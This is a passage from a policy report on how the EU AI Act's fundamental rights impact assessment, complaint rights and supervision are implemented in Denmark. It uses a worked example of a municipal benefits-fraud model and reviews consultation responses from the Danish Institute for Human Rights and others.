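The municipality first plans and scopes the assessment, deciding when to make it, who will do it, whom to consult and what resources they need. It sets up a team with a caseworker, a data specialist and a lawyer who knows fundamental rights, and makes a senior manager responsible. Ioana Tuta of the institute, quoted in ECNL's module, considers it important that the team be allowed to advise against using the system. The municipality therefore starts the assessment before it signs the contract.

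In the second phase, the team assesses the impacts and looks for ways to reduce them. It runs the model on last year's claims, with no consequences for anyone. The model flags 500 claims, of which 100 contain errors and 400 are correct. Among the 2,000 claimants born abroad, 160 have a correct claim flagged, or 8 percent. Among the other 8,000 claimants, 240 do, or 3 percent.

The team then writes down what could happen to these people. A caseworker might stop a payment because of a false flag, and a family might lose its home. More often, a claimant would get an unnecessary letter asking for documents. Many organisations score risks by multiplying severity by likelihood, each on a scale from 1 to 5. The stopped payment might score 5 × 1 = 5 and the letter 2 × 4 = 8, which would put the letter first. Under ENNHRI's approach, the stopped payment comes first because paying the money back later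 will not undo an eviction. The municipality decides that no caseworker may stop a payment before finding an actual error and hearing the claimant.

Consultation helps explain the gap between the groups. A local migrant association tells the team that many newcomers rent rooms informally, so their addresses do not match the official register. The model treats a mismatch as a sign of error. After the company removes this variable, the model flags 500 claims in a new test, and 80 of them contain errors. It now wrongly flags 120 of the claimants born abroad (6 percent) and 300 of the others (3.75 percent).

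In the third phase, the municipality decides whether to deploy the model and publishes a report. It has to compare using the model with doing without it. If 2 percent of all claims contain errors, 500 random checks would find about ten. The model finds 70 more, but it still burdens one group more than the other. Article 27 does not specify how large a gap is acceptable. The municipality could reject the model, ask for further changes or accept the remaining risk. If it chooses a six-month trial, it notifies the market surveillance authority, registers the summary and publishes its reasons, including why it preferred the model to random checks.

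Monitoring and review begin once the model is in use. The team compares the rates of false flags in the groups, reads the complaints and asks the migrant association what its members have experienced. If the rates return to 8 and 3 percent, the reasons for the decision no longer hold. The municipality should then suspend the model while it revises the assessment.

Much of this goes beyond Article 27. A municipality could comply with the law without consulting the association, comparing the model with random checks or publishing more than a summary.

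### The Commission's draft template

The Commission published a draft of the official template on 16 November 2026, almost a year after the guide came out. According to the Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the AI Office developed the draft with input from FRA, and its questions follow the structure of Article 27(1). An explanatory notice covers who must carry out the assessment, when, and how it relates to the provider's obligations.

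The consultation runs until 15 January 2027, and deployers had until 4 December 2026 to volunteer to test the draft on their own systems. The final template will be compulsory and will have a fillable online version. The Commission has done two of the things ENNHRI asked for, public consultation and accompanying guidance, though there is no evidence that it did so because of ENNHRI. A template that keeps closely to Article 27(1) has no obvious place for the question of whether AI is needed, and a deployer that only wants to comply will probably answer just the questions on the form. Respondents to the consultation can propose adding this one.

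### Who weighs the rights

Rikke Frank Jørgensen, a senior researcher at the institute, and Anja Møller Pedersen, a legal scholar at the University of Copenhagen, welcome the FRIA, because human rights law does not normally bind companies directly and the UN Guiding Principles are voluntary. But they make the more basic criticism that it moves the weighing of rights from the legislator to those who use the technology. The AI Act creates a duty to manage risks to rights and lets the deployer decide what balance is reasonable. Even if deployers can do this as competently as a parliament, the result has less democratic legitimacy.

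The municipality in the example had to do this. No elected legislator had decided whether 70 more detected errors could justify a higher rate of false flags for people born abroad. But public authorities have always had to apply general principles such as proportionality to individual cases, and a parliament could hardly set an acceptable error gap for every AI system. A municipality also answers to an elected council and the courts. The criticism applies more strongly to a bank, which has an interest in the outcome and does not have to publish its assessment. Jørgensen and Pedersen conclude that the model depends on effective supervision and on citizens who use their rights to an explanation and to complain.

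Other researchers doubt that deployers have the tools for the task. The Brussels research group d.pia.lab (2025) told the Commission that the notion of a risk to rights remained unclear, and asked for a more detailed method for judging how seriously a system interferes with them. Mantelero (2024) had already proposed elements for a model template in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*. Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025), in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, examine the FRIA with a focus on vulnerability and intersectionality, or how several grounds of disadvantage combine. The municipality's test compared people born abroad with everyone else, so the average could hide a high error rate for single mothers born abroad.

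Even with a better method, a deployer could still treat the assessment as a formality. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (Russo Botero and Scott, 2025), written for a Spanish coalition of 17 organisations, calls for active public participation in the assessments and enough transparency to make oversight and enforcement effective. In an accompanying summary, the consumer federation CECU (2025) compares existing methods and says the Dutch one encourages reflection but needs a facilitator to avoid superficial answers. Article 27 does not require a facilitator, and small municipalities may not have one.

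## Complaints, supervision and the institute's own powers

The Commission's 2021 proposal placed duties on the companies and authorities that supply or use AI, but gave people no direct way to complain when one of them broke the rules. The Danish Institute for Human Rights called this one of its main criticisms of the draft. It argued that without a way to complain, the promised protection could prove illusory, particularly against systematic violations. In January 2023 it asked the Parliament and the Council for a complaint procedure that was easy to use and effective.

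### The right to complain

The Council's position of December 2022 already included a direct right to complain, which the institute welcomed. The institute had criticised the lack of such a right earlier, in Altinget, but there is no evidence that the governments acted because of this criticism.

ENNHRI went further and wanted public bodies to be able to complain without a named victim. This would help when people do not know that a model has assessed them. If a municipality selects a claimant's case for a check, the claimant may never learn why, but an equality body could see from the statistics that the checks fall mostly on one group.

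Article 85 of the final Act lets any natural or legal person complain to the market surveillance authority if they have grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act. The complainant does not have to be personally affected, so the wording allows an association, and probably a public body with legal personality, to complain without naming a victim.

The authority must take the complaint into account in its supervision and handle it under its own procedures, but Article 85 of the Act does not entitle the complainant to a decision. Complainants have stronger rights under the GDPR, which requires the data protection authority to investigate a complaint to an appropriate extent and allows the complainant to go to court if three months pass without news of its progress or outcome.

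The weaker right is defensible because a market surveillance authority checks products, and it may do more good by correcting a fault that affects thousands of people than by ruling on each case. Article 85 also leaves other remedies in place, but people have to find the right one, and each body may deal with only part of their case. If a Danish municipality stops a woman's benefits after a model flags her claim, for example, she can appeal the decision to the National Social Appeals Board (Ankestyrelsen), complain about the use of her data to the Danish Data Protection Agency, and take a suspicion of ethnic discrimination to the Board of Equal Treatment (Ligebehandlingsnævnet). A fault in the model itself would be a matter for the market surveillance authority.

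To address this problem, the institute recommended in January 2023 that the government set up a network for supervisory and complaints bodies to share knowledge and experience of AI cases. It suggested including these three bodies and, in some circumstances, the Parliamentary Ombudsman. Through the network, the Appeals Board might learn from the Data Protection Agency that the same model had caused problems elsewhere, though the woman would still have no single place to complain.

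### The choice of a Danish authority

Article 70 requires each member state to designate at least one market surveillance authority and at least one notifying authority, which approves and monitors the organisations that certify AI systems. Both types of authority must work independently and impartially, and have enough permanent staff whose expertise includes AI, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights.

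In its January 2023 analysis, the institute said that a Danish supervisor would need to understand the technology and every right it affected, including freedom of expression and the protection of children. The analysis did not name an authority for the role. On 11 January 2024, after a political deal on the Act had been reached, Marya Akhtar, by then the institute's legal director, wrote to the Ministry of Justice. Her letter, *Nationalt tilsyn med AI-forordningens regler* (2024), described the Data Protection Agency as a natural choice.

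In the letter, Akhtar gave two reasons for preferring the agency. It had been among the first supervisors in Europe to start work on protecting people's rights when public authorities develop and use AI. It also supervised compliance with the GDPR, and the two sets of rules would have to work closely together, especially in the public sector. Her preference applied only if the government chose an existing authority rather than creating a new one.

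On 10 April 2024 the government announced instead that the Agency for Digital Government would supervise the Act. The Data Protection Agency's role remained uncertain over the summer, according to the law firms' association Danske Advokater. The draft law that the government sent out for consultation on 1 November named both agencies as market surveillance authorities without specifying what each would supervise.

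### The consultation on the first law

The engineers' association IDA supported the two appointments without reservation in its *Høringssvar vedr. forslag til lov om supplerende bestemmelser* (2024). The institute's reply of 29 November was more critical. It accepted that the Agency for Digital Government would be the central, coordinating authority and did not repeat the case for the Data Protection Agency, but it asked how the arrangement would work.

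The institute first pointed out that the draft did not explain how the two agencies would divide their tasks. Both would be able to demand all necessary information and enter business premises at any time without a court order. The institute considered it crucial for legal certainty that everyone could see who supervised which part of the Act and what would happen where the two areas overlapped. It recommended that the draft explain how shared enforcement would work in practice.

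Its other point concerned independence. The draft prohibited the authorities from taking instructions on AI cases, even from their own minister. But the same minister would still be the head of the Agency for Digital Government and could instruct it in its other work. The institute therefore thought it crucial that the ministries respect the agency's independence in practice. It did not propose a different organisation, though others did:

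| Respondent | Division of tasks | Choice of authority and independence |
|---|---|---|
| The institute | Explain it in the draft | Ensure respect for independence in practice |
| Danske Advokater | Define it and add rules on coordination | Organise the Agency for Digital Government like the Data Protection Agency |
| Data Ethics Council (Dataetisk Råd) | Clarify it if both agencies stay | Give the whole task to the Data Protection Agency |
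| Data Protection Agency | Specify its own tasks | Treat the two agencies as equals |
| Danske Regioner, for the five regions | Clarify it | Welcomed the Data Protection Agency's role |
| Dansk Industri | Make it unambiguous | Had doubts about using two authorities |
| Dansk Erhverv | Clarify it | Welcomed the Agency for Digital Government as coordinator |
| ATP, a public pension fund | Clarify how the two cooperate | Supported both |
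| IDA | No request | Supported both |

The institute was one of many respondents that asked for a change to the division of tasks. The Ministry of Digital Affairs responded by assigning each ban to one of the agencies and attributed the change to several of the replies.

The ministry conceded less on independence. In its consultation memo, *Høringsnotat om forslag til lov om supplerende bestemmelser til forordningen* (2024), it answered Danske Advokater at length and referred the institute to that answer. It wrote that the Act requires functional independence, that the government may not instruct the authorities in specific cases or influence their priorities and guidance, and that Denmark's general rules on conflicts of interest give further protection. It also noted that the AI Act demands less than the GDPR, under which a supervisory authority must choose its own staff and have sole direction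 of them. It considered the EU rules on market surveillance and digital services a closer parallel. It told the Data Ethics Council that the Act envisages supervision by sector, so the task need not go to data protection authorities alone.

The ministry has the stronger legal argument. Article 74(8) requires data protection authorities, or others that meet the same conditions of independence, to supervise high-risk systems used in policing, migration and the courts. The legislators evidently could have required the same independence for supervising other systems, but they did not.

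A minister can still influence an agency without giving it instructions if the minister also decides its budget or its director's career. The Data Ethics Council called for protection against such indirect pressure and asked how it would work for staff who report to the ministry on other matters. The Agency for Digital Government also runs large public IT systems and promotes the use of AI in the public sector, so it may have to judge projects that it has encouraged. The ministry addressed these concerns less fully than the question of instructions.

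Choosing the Data Protection Agency would have raised a problem of its own. Danske Advokater noted that the government planned to cut the agency's staff from 77 full-time positions in 2022 to 67 in 2028. The agency objected that the draft had not counted the cost of its new tasks.

### Which rules have a Danish supervisor

The minister introduced the bill, L 154, on 26 February 2025. Parliament adopted it as Law 467 of 14 May (Forsknings-, Uddannelses- og Digitaliseringsministeriet, *Lov om supplerende bestemmelser til forordningen om kunstig intelligens*, 2025), and it took effect on 2 August. The authorities can order a party to comply with the bans, temporarily stop the supply of a system that may pose a risk, and publish their decisions. These decisions can be challenged in court but not appealed to another administrative body. The ministry defended this as part of the authorities' independence,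 since a superior body could otherwise overturn their decisions.

Breaking a ban can lead to a fine, but according to the ministry's memo, public authorities can be fined only for activities comparable to those of a private business. If a municipality used a banned form of social scoring to decide on benefits, the Agency for Digital Government could order it to stop, but the municipality would probably not be fined.

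Law 467 covers only the bans. The government planned a second law for the rest of the Act, and the consultation on it began on 16 September 2025. According to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Høring over udkast til forslag til lov om supplerende bestemmelser* (2025), the new law would replace Law 467, add rules on high-risk systems and transparency, and take effect on 2 August 2026. In its *Høringssvar om forslag til lov om supplerende bestemmelser* (2025), the municipalities' association, KL, wanted a clear, unified structure and warned that having several market surveillance authorities could cause confusion. The institute had raised much the same concern a year earlier.

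The government introduced the bill, but it lapsed when Denmark held a general election in March 2026. The Act's transparency rules, such as those on labelling deepfakes, began to apply on 2 August without a Danish authority to enforce them. The ministry told the news agency Ritzau that it expected to reintroduce the bill as early as possible in the next parliamentary year, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). Johan Busse, who chairs the Data Ethics Council, said that a citizen who discovered an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain. Dansk Industri was also critical, because companies had to follow the rules but there was no authority they could ask for guidance.

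A month later, the Agency for Digital Government reported that it had completed its first inspections under the Act, in Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026). The telemarketing industry was among those inspected. The two reports seem to conflict, but they concern different rules. The inspections dealt with banned practices, for which Denmark has had authorities since August 2025:

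| Part of the AI Act | Supervisor under Law 467 or the Act |
|---|---|
| Bans on harmful manipulation, exploiting vulnerable people, social scoring, untargeted face scraping, and emotion recognition at work and in education | Agency for Digital Government |
| Bans on certain crime prediction and biometric categorisation | Data Protection Agency, except where the Danish opt-out applies |
| Banned practices in the courts' own use of AI | Courts Administration for administrative use; the courts themselves for judicial use |
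| Ban on live biometric identification by police | None, because of the opt-out |
| Ninth ban, on intimate images and child sexual abuse material | None named; Law 467 is older than the ban |
| Transparency duties | None named |
| High-risk systems | None named |
| General-purpose AI models | The Commission's AI Office |

The woman in the earlier example therefore had no Danish market surveillance authority to complain to about the model when Article 85 began to apply. The requirements for high-risk systems were not yet in force either, so she could not have complained of a breach of them. The lack of a surveillance authority is more serious for the transparency duties, because companies and authorities already have to comply with them.

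Denmark caused the 2026 delay itself, but a similar delay in 2025 came from the dates in the AI Act. The bans applied from 2 February 2025, but the rules on national authorities and penalties applied only from 2 August. When the trade union confederation FH criticised this, the ministry replied that the Act itself had set the dates and that people could go to court in the meantime.

### Article 77 and access to documents

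Denmark has designated the institute under Article 77 of the AI Act as a national public body that supervises or enforces EU law protecting fundamental rights, including the ban on discrimination. The article gives the institute a role alongside the authorities that enforce the Act, but the institute does not enforce the Act itself. The designation does not come from Law 467, which does not mention Article 77.

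Under the 2024 text, such a body could request any documentation that the Act requires for a high-risk use in Annex III, if it needed the documents for its work. It had to tell the market surveillance authority about the request. If the documents did not show whether someone had violated fundamental rights, the body could ask that authority to organise a technical test of the system.

Article 77 could add considerably to the institute's powers by giving it access to the instructions for a benefits model, the provider's risk management documents and the municipality's fundamental rights impact assessment. The institute could use these documents to examine a pattern that no single complaint would reveal, though its conclusions would still be only advisory.

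The Digital Omnibus on AI changed how fundamental rights bodies obtain the documents. Under the Commission's proposal of November 2025, a body would send a reasoned request to the market surveillance authority instead of approaching the provider or deployer itself. The authority would give it access, obtaining the documents first where necessary. The proposal also required the two to cooperate and assist each other.

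The Commission presented this as a clarification that would strengthen cooperation. One practical advantage is that a company would deal with one authority instead of several, and would not have to work out whether each body that wrote to it had the right to see its trade secrets. A small human rights institution might also benefit, because a market surveillance authority has technical staff and can act against a company that refuses to answer.

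ENNHRI and Equinet objected to the change in March 2026. Their members would depend on another authority for evidence they could previously request themselves. That authority may have other priorities, and it may interpret a request more narrowly than the body that made it. The change will make little difference if the authority passes documents on quickly and doesn't question the reasons for a request.

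The objection is stronger in Denmark because of the dispute over independence. If the Agency for Digital Government became the authority for public benefits systems, the institute would have to go through an agency under a minister to obtain documents about the public sector's own AI. The institute's 2024 call for independence in practice would then also concern its own access to documents. Denmark must first name an authority for high-risk systems, because until it does, the institute has nowhere to send a request for documents. Most of the documentation will not be compulsory until December 2027, which leaves time to solve this.

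### Danish rules for public authorities

The institute never expected the AI Act to settle how Danish authorities may use AI in their decisions. It had been asking for guidance since 2021, and Akhtar's letter of January 2024 also called for national regulation of models that make or support decisions about citizens. She wanted the government to consider these national rules together with the choice of supervisor. A case about a benefits model may well involve both the national rules and the AI Act, and a supervisor that can apply only the AI Act might find the system compliant even though the decision is unlawful.

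In October 2023 the Data Protection Agency published guidance for public authorities on what to do before they start using AI, together with a survey of AI across the public sector. The survey addressed the institute's 2021 criticism that no such overview existed.

On 14 September 2026 the government opened a consultation on Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Forslag til lov om offentlige myndigheders og organers udvikling og anvendelse* (2026), a draft law on how public bodies develop and use AI systems when they process personal data. Comments were due by 12 October. The bill revises an earlier draft, and the Data Protection Agency said it would examine the changes, according to Telecompaper's *Denmark publishes draft bill on use of AI by public organisations*.

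Telecompaper calls the proposal the "AI Authorisation Act". Legislation in this area fits the institute's 2021 call for an express legal basis for fully automated decisions, but permission to process data mainly helps the authority. The woman whose benefits were stopped would also need to know that a model had flagged her claim and which information about her it had used. The institute had also recommended disclosing this.
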